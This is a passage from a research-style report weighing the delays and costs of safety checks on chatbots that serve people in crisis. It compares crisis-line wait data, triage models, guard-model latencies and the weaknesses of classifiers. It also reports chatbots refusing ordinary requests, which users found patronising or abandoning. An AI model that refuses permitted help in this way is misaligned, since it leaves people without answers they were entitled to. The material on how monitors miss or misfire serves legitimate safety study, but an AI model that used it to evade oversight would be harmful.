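The overall hang-up rate probably changed little between September 2025, when it was 10.4%, and July 2026. The 9.4% figure for July leaves out people who gave up after reaching the backup queue. About 18% of callers in that queue hung up in September, and if the same share did so in July, the overall rate would be about 10.2%.

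Other lines answer faster. The Veterans Crisis Line took an average of 8.6 seconds to answer calls and 27.1 seconds for texts in fiscal 2025, according to Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026), so a crisis line can answer texts quickly. The veterans' line has more than 1,100 staff of its own, whereas 988 depends on local centres. In a survey cited by Nextgov, 71% of those centres' leaders said they were short of staff.

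### Do people leave because they wait?

Some comparisons suggest that more people leave when waits are longer. In October 2022, when people waited an average of 27 seconds for a chat, 1.2% left before a counsellor answered. In September 2025, when the average wait was more than ten times as long, 23% left. Differences between states suggest the same. In July 2026, Mississippi and Rhode Island both answered calls in under two seconds on average, and fewer than 2% of callers hung up. In Texas, the average was 49 seconds and 19% hung up.

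But the average wait is only loosely related to the share of people who leave. Virginia's callers waited 38 seconds on average in the same month and 7.8% of them left, while North Carolina's waited 28 seconds and 14.4% left. The average wait for chats was about three and a half minutes in both June 2024 and August 2025, yet 29% of people left in the first month and 13% in the second.

Nevada is the clearest example of waits getting longer while abandonment stayed about the same. In *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, Toro Ruilowa, Chea and colleagues (2026) examined 42,268 calls routed to the state's centres from January to November 2025. The average wait rose from 17 seconds in January to 34 in July, but abandonment stayed between 10.5% and 12.1% throughout the period, with a mean of 11.3%. If each extra second drove many callers away, abandonment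 should have risen noticeably when the wait doubled. The study used monthly averages for one state, so a small effect is still possible.

Longer waits also give callers more time to change their mind, lose the signal or hear someone come into the room, which explains part of the link between waiting and leaving. Some of these reasons have nothing to do with impatience, and a queue that lasts a second and a half leaves no time for any of them.

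People who texted in September 2025 waited 16 times as long as people who called, but they abandoned the wait about half as often. Texters don't have to stay on the line, so they can put the phone down and do something else. They may also give up without the system registering it. If a counsellor replies 16 minutes later to someone who has stopped looking, the system may well record the text as answered.

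An AI chat window is probably more like 988's web chat than its phone line. But a person who opens ChatGPT expects a reply within seconds and has no reason to think they are in a queue, so they may leave sooner than someone who knows a counsellor is coming.

If waiting explains the whole difference between Mississippi, where 1.8% of callers hung up, and the September 2025 national rate of 10.4%, and each second matters equally, then one extra second would lose roughly one caller in 380, and 20 extra seconds about one in 19. These estimates are probably too high for phone calls, because waiting is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Even so, a one-second check would drive away few people, while a 20-second one could drive away enough to matter. The delay could also make the answer arrive too late for someone who stays.

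### What the count leaves out

A 988 contact counts as abandoned if the person disconnects after choosing a service but before a counsellor answers. According to SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*, the average wait is also measured only from that choice. So the published wait excludes time spent listening to the menu, and anyone who hangs up during the menu is missing from both the abandonment and wait figures.

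The opening phone menu is the closest human parallel to an added safety step, since every caller has to get through it before help can begin. One 988 official has said that longer menus delay care and lead more people to hang up. This is an experienced person's judgment rather than a measurement, and the usual figures couldn't confirm it because they only cover what happens after the menu.

Chats provide some indirect support. The pre-chat survey also asks whether people are having thoughts of suicide. SAMHSA officials told GAO that shortening this survey was one reason the number of contacts had grown. If they are right, the longer version had been turning away people who were never included in any abandonment rate. The officials also credited advertising and seasonal changes, so nobody can tell how many people the extra questions turned away.

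A crisis line's phone menu can be worth the delay it adds. The 988 menu has included a specialised service for LGBTQ young people, which closed in July 2025 and is running again, according to KFF's *988's LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026). Every caller spends a few seconds hearing about that option, and some of them reach a counsellor who is better prepared to help. An input check on a chatbot also delays everyone so that some people get better help, but users don't get to choose an option.

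A new definition can also change the figures without any change in the service. Georgia's contract with Carelon Behavioral Health, the company that runs its crisis lines, required an abandonment rate of 3% or less. Performance fell in 2025 after Carelon dropped a subcontractor that managed staffing, and the state's commissioner for behavioural health complained that the rate had reached 18%. According to Healthbeat's *When suicidal calls come in, who answers?*, the state then narrowed its definition of abandonment. The new definition, which lowered the rate without any more calls being answered, counts only callers who disconnect after more than 30 seconds on hold and leaves out calls that go to a backup centre.

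Both changes have some justification. Someone who hangs up after five seconds may have dialled the wrong number, and a caller who moves to a backup centre may still get help. But 30 seconds is nearly as long as the average national wait, so the rule excludes many people who left during an ordinary wait. Under the Lifeline's broader definition, callers abandoned 9.6% of the calls routed to Georgia's centres in July 2026.

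A developer who applied Georgia's rule to a chatbot would record no abandonment during a 20-second safety check, because the rule excludes people who leave that early. A more useful measure for a chatbot would be the share of people who close the window or stop replying during the delay, counted from the moment they press send.

Average waits can mislead in a similar way, because they include only the people who got an answer. If one caller gets through after 20 seconds and another hangs up after three minutes, the average time to answer is 20 seconds. If the second caller had instead reached a counsellor after four minutes, the average would have risen to 2 minutes 10 seconds, and the line would have looked worse even though it had helped one more person. A chatbot's average latency would also look better than it was if its developer left out unfinished requests.

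### Why leaving is a weak measure of harm

There were almost 76,000 abandoned calls, texts and chats in September 2025, but in many of these cases the line did not fail a person in danger.

SAMHSA told GAO that people disconnect for reasons that include changing their minds and technical faults. Officials in one state described a small number of people who call hundreds of times a week, often hanging up until they reach a particular staff member. Such callers can distort a small state's figures. Nevada had about 430 abandoned calls in an average month of 2025, and one person who hung up 25 times a week would account for nearly a quarter of them. Someone who hangs up, immediately calls back and gets through is also counted twice, as one abandoned call and one answered call.

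The abandonment rate also misses harm that happens during the wait. A caller who waits 12 minutes and then reaches a counsellor counts as a success, even if they swallowed something in the ninth minute. The average wait for texts in September 2025 was nine minutes. On the simple model used earlier, a random wait of that length would bring help too late about 30% of the time for someone who has only half an hour between deciding and acting.

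Which callers hang up matters more than how many. A 10% rate is nothing to worry about if they are mostly people who feel a little better, but could be disastrous if they are mostly the people in most danger. Monthly totals can't distinguish these cases, and neither GAO nor Toro Ruilowa and colleagues had records of individual callers or of what later happened to them.

There is better evidence that reaching 988 helps. PBS News' *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (2026) describes a study that found nearly 4,400 fewer suicides among young people than projected in the line's first two and a half years, or 11% fewer. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents' Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) reports a difference of 18% in the states that used 988 most, but notes that the data do not prove causation. If the line does save lives, some people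 presumably die because they can't reach it. But this evidence is about the effect of having the line at all, and doesn't show whether a 40-second wait does more harm than a ten-second one.

A better study would compare people who contacted a crisis line in a busy minute with people who contacted it in a quiet one. Chance would largely decide who waited, especially if both groups contacted the same centre at the same time of day. The researchers would then need to follow both groups through hospital and death records, including the people who gave up waiting. This would be difficult on a confidential line, where staff may know little more than a phone number. The study would also need a very large number of people because deaths would be rare.

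Chatbot developers could do part of this more easily, because their systems already vary in speed from minute to minute and they can see whether a person writes again. They could compare how many people in distress kept talking after waiting one second for a reply and after waiting ten. That would still not measure harm, but it would test the effect of delay on chatbots rather than on crisis lines.

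### Automated triage

In the examples so far, safety steps mostly add to the wait, but two crisis services have used automated checks to shorten it for the people in most danger.

Crisis Text Line is a US charity whose trained volunteers answer texts. When more people are texting than the volunteers can handle, a machine-learning model uses their opening messages to move those who seem to be at high risk to the front of the queue. The charity trained the model on its own past conversations, so it can detect signs of danger that a list of obvious words would miss. For example, the charity's analysts found that the word "ibuprofen" was a far stronger sign than "suicide" that a texter would need emergency services. A model like that might flag the message about the pills as urgent.

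The charity has reported that its model identifies 86% of people at severe, imminent risk of suicide, which means it misses 14%. The 86% figure doesn't measure how many less urgent texters the model moves forward by mistake, and each of those mistakes makes someone else wait.

Reordering a queue doesn't add volunteers, so a shorter wait for some means a longer wait for others. Suppose everyone waits ten minutes, and a model then moves a tenth of the texters forward so that they wait only one. If the conversations are equally long, the other nine-tenths wait an average of 11 minutes. This seems an excellent trade, since the extra minute matters much less to most of them. But a person at high risk whom the model misses also waits about 11 minutes, slightly longer than without the model.

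The second system, Crisis Message Detector 1, worked on a slower service. Cerebral, a US online mental health provider, let patients message their care teams, and a message about suicide could wait for hours among questions about prescriptions and appointments. Swaminathan, López and colleagues described the detector in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health crisis chat messages* (2023).

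The system first uses a keyword filter to pick out messages that contain any of a set of worrying terms. A logistic regression then estimates how likely each of those messages is to describe a crisis, such as suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-harm or domestic violence. This simple statistical model gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The system sends the likely crises to specialists, who read the messages and decide what to do. The researchers trained the system on only 721 messages, about a third of which were possible crises.

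In a test on the 102,471 messages that patients sent in October 2022, the detector caught 98% of the crisis messages, and about two-thirds of the messages it flagged were real crises. Before Cerebral introduced the detector, a specialist typically took about nine hours to assess a crisis message. Afterwards, the daily median was between 8 and 13 minutes. Other accounts give rounded figures of ten hours before and under ten minutes after.

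That is a large improvement, and it didn't require advanced AI. The original wait was long enough to cut by about nine hours, whereas a live crisis line that already answers in 34 seconds has little left to cut. Crisis messages also made up well under 1% of the total, so specialists could read every flagged message almost immediately.

The false alarms also did little harm, unlike those of a blocking check. When the detector flagged a harmless message, a specialist spent a moment reading it, and the patient probably never knew.

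The study compared the periods before and after the change without a control group, so other improvements at the company may have helped. It measured the time until a specialist assessed the message, and didn't show that fewer patients came to harm. A message with none of the listed terms never reaches the statistical model, even if the patient is in crisis. The 98% figure also depends on someone finding the crises that the detector missed, which is hard to do reliably among 100,000 messages. Several of the researchers worked for Cerebral.

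Both systems saved time because human attention was scarce and a quick check could direct it to the right person. A chatbot can answer everyone at once, so nobody is waiting in a queue, and a check before its answer can only add delay. Triage could still help where a chatbot hands people over to humans, for example by deciding which conversations a company's reviewers see first.

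## How much delay automated checks add

A safety check uses computing power, which the developer pays for, and may also make the person wait. Even a check that uses little computing power can delay every answer if nothing appears on the screen until it finishes, while one that uses a lot may add no delay if it runs while the model is busy anyway.

Yu and colleagues simulated two ways of running SentGuard, their sentence-by-sentence check. The average test answer had 16 chunks of about ten tokens, and each chunk took 36 milliseconds to check. The checks added 576 milliseconds to the answer when the model stopped writing during each one, but only 36 milliseconds when it wrote the next chunk in the meantime, at any writing speed up to 160 tokens a second.

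Input checks that start alongside the model save time in the same way. Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, documents a mode in which such a check delays the reply only if it finishes after the model. If the check takes a second and the model needs 0.8 seconds, the person waits an extra 0.2 seconds. If a reasoning model thinks for ten seconds before writing, almost any input check would finish first and add no delay. Although slow, the models that OpenAI once planned to use for people in distress would have left time for a careful check.

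### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published detailed figures on how much computation one of its checks uses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system doesn't look for self-harm, but a developer could train a similar one to do so.

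As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The first stage of Anthropic's system is a *probe*, a formula that multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. The system averages this score over successive tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe needs very little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

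The probe screens all traffic. When its score passes a threshold, a stronger classifier checks the person's message and the answer together. Anthropic built this classifier from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The probe can flag readily because a flag leads only to a second check, as in the first stage of Sword Health's cascade.

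Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. The version Anthropic described in 2025 had refused 0.38%. The improvement is probably smaller than the difference between those last two figures, because the team's rebuilt copy of the older system refused only 0.073% of real traffic.

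The extra computing the checks need fell much further. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% if it guarded Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first version. That is consistent with the paper's measurement that the new system needed 3.5% as much computing as the old one, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

Cunningham and colleagues don't report how much delay the checks add, and the 1% figure can't be used as a measure of it. The probe presumably adds almost none. For the 5.5% of traffic that goes to the second classifier, the delay depends on whether the system holds the text while that classifier checks it. They write that a flag blocks all later content, but that leaves open whether the person has already seen the words just before it.

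The flag rate doesn't apply to suicide risk either. OpenAI estimates that the share of ChatGPT messages with signs of suicide risk is also 0.05%, so a check that flagged only 0.05% of messages would have to make no errors to catch them all. A realistic self-harm check has to flag several times as many, so more people would wait for the second stage.

### How long separate guard models take

Many developers can't read a model's activations, because they rent the model from another company. They use a separate guard model, which reads only the text.

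Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and apps, offers a check that uses Llama Guard 3 8B, a later version of the classifier that Inan and colleagues introduced. Cloudflare warns in *Usage considerations* that the check typically adds about 500 milliseconds per request, and more for long texts. In *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, Arora (2025) ran another guard model on rented servers and waited 1 to 1.5 seconds for each verdict.

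Researchers who time the guard model without the surrounding service report much shorter delays. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) collects several timings on an H100, a powerful AI chip, and *RealGuard* (2026) times guards of three sizes. The ride-hailing company Uber has also published figures from a working product. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a blocking check on both the messages sent to Uber's customer-facing AI agents and the agents' answers.

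| Source | Date | What ran | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora | September 2025 | Qwen3Guard 0.6B, rented A10G or A100 chip | 1.02 or 1.18 s |
| Arora | September 2025 | Qwen3Guard 4B, rented A10G or A100 chip | 1.39 or 1.42 s |
| *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* | February 2026 | Llama Guard 3, H100 chip | Over 57 ms |
| *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* | February 2026 | Llama Prompt Guard 2, H100 chip | About 9 ms |
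| Cloudflare | August 2026 | Llama Guard 3 8B, Cloudflare's own servers | About 500 ms |
| *RealGuard* | August 2026 | Guards with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters | 29, 50 and 68 ms |
| Pal and colleagues | October 2026 | Uber's guardrail in production | Median 19–25 ms |

These figures show the range of reported delays, but they can't be used to rank the checks. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) warns that studies can't be compared directly because they differ in hardware, batch size and settings.

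Still, the gap between 57 and 500 milliseconds is large for guards of the same family. In Arora's results, the larger Qwen3Guard model had nearly seven times as many parameters as the smaller one but took only about a third longer, and a more powerful chip didn't help. Most of the delay therefore probably came from sending the request to the guard and back and from other overhead, not from judging the text. A developer could avoid much of that overhead by running the guard beside the answering model.

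Guards that reason in writing before they decide are slower. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning increased a guard's delay by 170.7%, or by 34.9% when the guard could write only one sentence. Newer guards avoid most of this delay by reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reached a verdict without an explanation 133 times as fast as the written-reasoning guard used to train it when each handled one request at a time, and 23 times as fast with 50 requests at once.

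A written explanation can still be useful to a human reviewer, but the check can produce it after the verdict. In *RealGuard*, the explanation takes another 218 to 245 milliseconds, and the person in the chat doesn't need to wait for it.

### Releasing an answer a sentence at a time

When a check has to wait for a streamed answer to finish, that wait can be longer than the check itself. Cloudflare handles streaming in two ways, depending on which of its addresses the developer's app contacts. At one address, the service collects the full answer and checks it before delivering it in one piece, so the person can wait a long time to see anything. At the other, it checks the answer and records the result, but delivers the whole answer even if the check finds a problem.

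Checking each sentence separately lets the person start reading sooner than checking the whole answer at the end. Suppose a model writes 60 tokens a second, each check takes 200 milliseconds, and a 400-token answer has 20 sentences of equal length. Ignoring the time before the model starts writing, the whole answer takes 400/60, or 6.67 seconds, to write, so with one check at the end the person sees nothing for about 6.9 seconds. The first sentence takes 20/60, or 0.33 seconds, to write, so with its own check it can appear after about 0.5 seconds.

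The last sentence also appears after 6.9 seconds, so the person gets the complete answer no later than before. Each check finishes before the next sentence is ready, and every sentence arrives 0.2 seconds later than it would without a check.

This works only if the guard checks each sentence faster than the model writes the next one. Otherwise, finished sentences queue up. The table assumes that the guard checks one sentence at a time and that checking a full answer takes no longer than checking a sentence.

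| Time per check | First sentence appears | Last sentence appears | Whole answer, held for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 ms | 0.37 s | 6.70 s | 6.70 s |
| 200 ms | 0.53 s | 6.87 s | 6.87 s |
| 500 ms | 0.83 s | 10.33 s | 7.17 s |
| 1.2 s | 1.53 s | 24.33 s | 7.87 s |

The person would hardly notice the 24 seconds in the last row. A 20-token sentence has about 15 words, which most adults take around four seconds to read, and a new sentence arrives every 1.2 seconds. The wait for the first sentence matters most, and even with this slow check it is 1.5 seconds instead of nearly eight.

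Someone who asks what happens after an overdose benefits if the model puts "call emergency services now" first. With a 200-millisecond check, an opening sentence of sympathy would delay the instruction to 0.87 seconds, and the person would also have to read the sympathy first.

Amazon's Bedrock checks even smaller pieces, of 50 characters each unless the developer changes the interval, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). That is roughly 12 tokens, which the model in the example writes in 200 milliseconds, so a 200-millisecond check would only just keep up. Faster models leave less time for each check. In the SentGuard simulation, the added delay rose from 36 to 102.5 milliseconds when the model wrote 320 tokens a second.

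### Checks on unfinished answers

A check on an unfinished answer has less information. "You'll probably feel fine for several hours" is dangerous if the answer ends there, but a useful warning if the next sentence is "but the damage may already have started, so go to hospital now". Researchers have tried checking every token, checking every sentence, and predicting how an answer will continue.

ADTGuard checks every token before releasing it. Like Anthropic's probe, it reads the answering model's activations, but it chooses which four layers to read for each token because the most useful signs of danger aren't always in the same layers. On five general safety test sets, its F1 scores ranged from 73.9 to 93.6. F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only when a check catches most unsafe answers and most of its flags are correct. *ADTGuard* reports that the check adds 2.33 milliseconds per token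 on an A800 chip. A 1,024-token answer took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3, but the text still appeared at about 47 tokens a second, faster than anyone reads.

Checking every token can still let some harmful words reach the user. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for disguised insults about someone's weight. The score rose only as the insults accumulated, so ADTGuard didn't stop the answer until token 105, after the user had received four of them.

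Across five test sets, SentGuard caught an average of about 80% of unsafe answers by the end of their first sentence and 90.5% by the end of their second. Some of the answers it didn't flag in the first sentence probably hadn't become unsafe yet, so they shouldn't all count as misses. SentGuard also flagged an average of 7.41% of safe answers at some point, and 15.2% on one test set. The tests include deliberately difficult cases, but blocking even one safe answer in 14 would be hard to justify in a crisis service.

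In *ADTGuard*'s retest, SentGuard scored below ADTGuard on four of the five sets. The gap was ten or eleven points on the two sets where the testers made SentGuard check every ten tokens, and less than two points on the two where it checked whole sentences, as its designers intended. ADTGuard also had the advantage of reading the model's activations. SentGuard doesn't need them, so it can guard a model that the developer only rents.

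The third method tries to act before harmful text appears. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a guard called StreamGuard to forecast how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. They had four language models write 16 possible endings for each of many unfinished answers, and had another safety model score the endings. StreamGuard learned to predict the average score from the unfinished answer alone.

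The researchers tested it on 813 unsafe answers. It intervened on time, meaning by the end of the first unsafe sentence, in 92.6% of them, late in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. If the system shows each token as soon as the model writes it, a person could read "sleep it off" in full and the intervention would still count as on time. Holding back one sentence would prevent this, but would add the fraction of a second worked out above.

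StreamGuard takes between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision on an H100, depending on its size. It runs alongside the answering model, so it adds no noticeable delay as long as it keeps pace. The largest version barely keeps up with a small model that writes a token every 9.8 milliseconds, but easily keeps up with a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes about 99 milliseconds per token.

| | *ADTGuard* | Yu and colleagues (SentGuard) | Kavumba and colleagues (StreamGuard) |
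|---|---|---|---|
| When it checks | Every token, before release | Every sentence, before release | Every token, with a forecast |
| Test material | Five safety sets | Five safety sets | 813 unsafe answers |
| Unsafe answers | F1 of 73.9 to 93.6 | 90.5% caught within two sentences | 92.6% on time, 4.9% missed |
| Added time | 2.33 ms per token | 36 ms per answer, in simulation | 2.4–9.5 ms per decision, in parallel |

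Guards can intervene too early. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark where the unsafe content began in 300 answers, then compared those points with where guards intervened. Two guards trained on token-by-token labels tended to intervene before anything unsafe had appeared. The researchers think these guards were reacting to isolated keywords. A good answer about an overdose has to use alarming words, often in its first sentence, so a guard that reacts to keywords might cut it off before it gives the emergency number.

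Kavumba and colleagues would call some early interventions correct forecasts, but their main test can't distinguish a forecast from a guess. All 813 answers in it were unsafe, so stopping at the first word would have counted as on time. Better evidence comes from a separate set of safe answers that resemble unsafe ones, of which StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5%. But none of these results comes from a test devoted to people in crisis, for whom reacting to keywords would do the most harm.

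### How much delay people notice

A common rule of thumb in software design, popularised by the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen in the 1990s, is that a response within 0.1 seconds feels instant. People notice a delay of one second but don't lose their train of thought, and their attention wanders after about ten seconds. Uber's target of under 100 milliseconds is short enough to feel instant by this rule, but Pal and colleagues set it as a design limit and didn't test what their users noticed.

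By this rule, a guard that runs at the same time as the answering model adds a delay that readers won't notice. The 500 milliseconds that Cloudflare quotes would be noticeable but minor, and a wait of 1 to 1.5 seconds would be obvious. Holding a full answer for seven seconds comes close to the point where people look for something else to do. Chatbot users may be more patient, since many are used to waiting for reasoning models. However, the rule doesn't come from studies of people in crisis, and a frightened person may be less patient.

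People tolerate much less delay in speech. In 2009, the linguist Tanya Stivers and colleagues compared how quickly people answered yes-or-no questions in ten languages, and the average gap was about 0.2 seconds. A 0.5-second check would more than triple that gap, even if the voice system were otherwise as quick as a person. A 1.5-second silence after "I took all my pills" could easily sound like shock, disapproval, or a dropped call.

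But only the first check has to cause a silence. A sentence of 15 words takes about six seconds to say, so the system can check the second sentence while it speaks the first, and even a guard that takes 1.4 seconds will finish in time. The system could fill that first silence with a short phrase that clinicians have approved in advance, such as "I'm here with you", which needs no check.

This assumes that the system writes its answer as text and then reads it aloud, but some newer models produce speech directly. Yu and colleagues point out that SentGuard handles only text and that harmful content in audio may lack clear sentence boundaries, so developers would need another way to divide it.

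### The slowest checks

Most of these figures are averages or medians, and the slowest checks take much longer. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) timed a small classifier on a T4, an older and cheaper chip. The median check took 41 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took 326 milliseconds or more. At Uber, the cutoff for the slowest 1% rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds as traffic increased, so the slowest checks missed the target at the busiest times.

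*Gate AI* (2026), a company's report on its own security cascade, gives a mean time of 104 milliseconds, but few requests took close to that long. About 90% needed only the first stage and typically finished in 53 milliseconds, while the slowest 5% took at least 571 milliseconds. If a crisis service used this or any other cascade that holds the answer until the checks finish, many of the users in danger would be among those who wait longest.

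Checking an answer in pieces also makes at least one slow check more likely. If one check in a hundred is slow, independently of the others, an answer with 20 checks has an 18% chance of including a slow one. A pause in the middle of an answer usually goes unnoticed because the person is still reading, but they will notice a slow check on the first sentence.

By far the longest delays occur when the guard isn't already running. Some hosting services shut down an idle model to save money and load it again when a request arrives. Arora measured these *cold starts* at 19 to 39 seconds. On the simple model used earlier, a 39-second delay would make an answer too late about 13% of the time for someone with five minutes between deciding and acting. People who write at quiet hours are most likely to face this wait, because nobody else has used the service for a while. The developer can prevent it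 by paying extra to keep a copy of the guard running all night.

### Timeouts

A *timeout* is the longest the system will wait for a check. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* is a setup guide for AISIX, a gateway that passes requests between apps and AI models. Its sample settings give Amazon's check two seconds. If the check hasn't finished by then, the system fails closed, blocking the message or answer. The guide has separate switches for failing open on the person's message and on the model's answer. This is useful because failing open is less risky for the message, since the output check can still catch a bad answer if the input check times out.

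The right timeout depends on how long the slow checks take. In the Gate AI measurements, no check took longer than 699 milliseconds, so a one-second timeout would have cut off none of them. A 500-millisecond timeout would have cut off most of the second-stage checks, which examine suspicious requests. Failing open would then release those requests without a careful check, and failing closed would block them all, including false alarms. The median check took 53 milliseconds, so a developer who looked only at the median might think 500 milliseconds was more than enough.

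Cloudflare's service lets developers block, flag or ignore each category of harm. If the guard doesn't respond and *any* category is set to "block", the service blocks the request. Suppose a developer blocks defamation but only flags suicide and self-harm, so that people in distress always get an answer. During an outage, the service would still block the message about the pills because of the defamation setting.

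Whether a system should fail open or closed when its output check fails depends on how often the model would answer harmfully and how much worse a harmful answer is than no answer. Suppose again that the model would answer 5% of risky messages harmfully. If the system fails open, one person in 20 gets a harmful answer. If it fails closed, none of the 20 gets an answer. Failing open is then better unless a harmful answer is more than 20 times as bad as no answer. If the model answered only 1% of risky messages harmfully, a harmful answer would have to be more than 100 times as bad.

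The case for failing closed is stronger when the timeout happens in the second stage of a cascade that checks the model's answers, because the first stage has already found those answers suspicious. If one in five of them is harmful, failing closed is better when a harmful answer is more than five times as bad as no answer. Showing a fixed emergency reply after a timeout also strengthens the case, but that reply must not depend on the guard, or the same outage will take it down too. Developers can test this by switching the guard off and sending the message about the pills.

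## What a wrongful block or a generic referral costs

When a check raises a false alarm, or fails and blocks the answer by default, the person may get an error message, a helpline number or nothing. The harm depends on how often this happens and on what the person does next.

Suppose 1% of 100,000 conversations involve real risk, which is roughly the share clinicians found in a random sample of Ash conversations. The table uses the 92% sensitivity that Areias and colleagues measured for Sword Health's system. It shows results for the 85% specificity they measured and for a higher specificity of 98%.

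| | 85% specificity | 98% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations flagged | 920 | 920 |
| Risky conversations missed | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 14,850 | 1,980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 5.8% | 31.7% |

The first column is probably too pessimistic for suicide risk, because all the false alarms in that test concerned harm to others. But even at 98% specificity, about two in three flags are wrong.

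The rarer the risk, the more false alarms a check raises for each correct flag. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (cited in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, a 2025 study by Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues of people who turned to chatbots in a crisis). At that rate, a check with 98% specificity that assessed each of 100,000 users once would correctly flag 138 of the 150 who showed these signs and wrongly flag 1,997 others.

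Published accuracy figures can hide this problem, because test sets often contain a far higher share of crises than real traffic does. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock report that a classifier at Koko, a peer-support app, was right 90% of the time when it flagged a test post. Its sensitivity was 64% and its specificity 98%, which implies that about one test post in five was a crisis. If only 1% of posts were crises, its flags would be right about a quarter of the time.

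The 14,850 wrongly flagged people all lose their answers if a flag ends the conversation, but not if it only adds a banner. Someone wrongly flagged isn't at risk of harming themselves or others but may still need an urgent answer, like a parent whose toddler has swallowed tablets. If one in 100 of the wrongly flagged people had an emergency like that, ending the conversation would cut off about 149 of them with the 85% check and about 20 with the 98% check.

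### How people experience a refusal

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people in the United States who used chatbots for mental health support, along with 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had met a refusal when seeking support, counting both flat refusals and softer replies that steer the conversation elsewhere.

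Several users complained that the chatbot had misread them. One had mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, though he could have a couple when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He found this patronising because he already knew he could see one, and he began to wonder who else might see what he had written. When another user asked about a prayer, the chatbot said it couldn't break curses.

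Others felt ashamed or abandoned. One user said the first refusal felt like an accusation, and another said it was like losing a friend. A professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

Softer wording didn't always solve this. One experienced user preferred flat refusals because she could tell that she had triggered a rule. When the chatbot worked stock phrases into a normal reply, she struggled to tell what had changed. ChatGPT users made a similar complaint about silent model switching. She liked the wording in the companion app Replika, which attributes the problem to the app's limits and says it is still learning to talk about the topic.

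The survey ratings are milder than these quotations. Participants rated the effects of refusals in written scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4, although individual ratings varied widely. The two groups together rated the long-term effects (4.07) more favourably than the immediate ones (3.49). Tang and colleagues took the scenarios mostly from news reports and Reddit posts, which tend to describe bad experiences, so the ratings may make refusals look worse than they usually are.

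Some people come to value a referral, but a fixed reply would give the same text to people in very different circumstances. One user was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it "did the right thing" and wished he had listened sooner. He also pointed out that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another user, who has a disability, feared that calling 988 could bring the police to her home, and she called standard advice such as taking a walk outside ableist.

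The professionals generally supported referrals, although one said that a bare crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". They thought an unpredictable AI reply in a crisis was more dangerous. One suggested asking the person which of two crisis services they would be more likely to use, to give them a choice and a reason to keep talking.

Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. About 79% were satisfied with the conversation, and 60% took a constructive step afterwards. Some tried a coping technique the chatbot had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%), or talked to a friend or relative (18%). None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested one. One person grew more and more frustrated at being told to call a helpline, and eventually went to sleep.

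These results suggest that a block can deprive someone of both the next reply and whatever the rest of the conversation might have led to. But they can't show that the conversations caused the constructive steps. There was no comparison group, the participants had volunteered for a study about using AI in a crisis, and only four of them had turned to the chatbot while actively thinking about suicide.

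Patients at a German psychotherapy clinic were much less impressed. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026), 82 of the 121 patients who had used a chatbot in a personal crisis (68%) said it hadn't helped. These patients were recruited at routine first visits to the clinic, so they were probably less enthusiastic about AI to begin with. The questionnaire didn't ask about refusals, so the result can't be attributed to them. It is still relevant to how much harm a block does, because losing an answer matters less if the answer wouldn't have helped.

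### Whether people use the referral

A referral helps only if the person acts on it. The Koko trial tested whether a short automated message could make that more likely.

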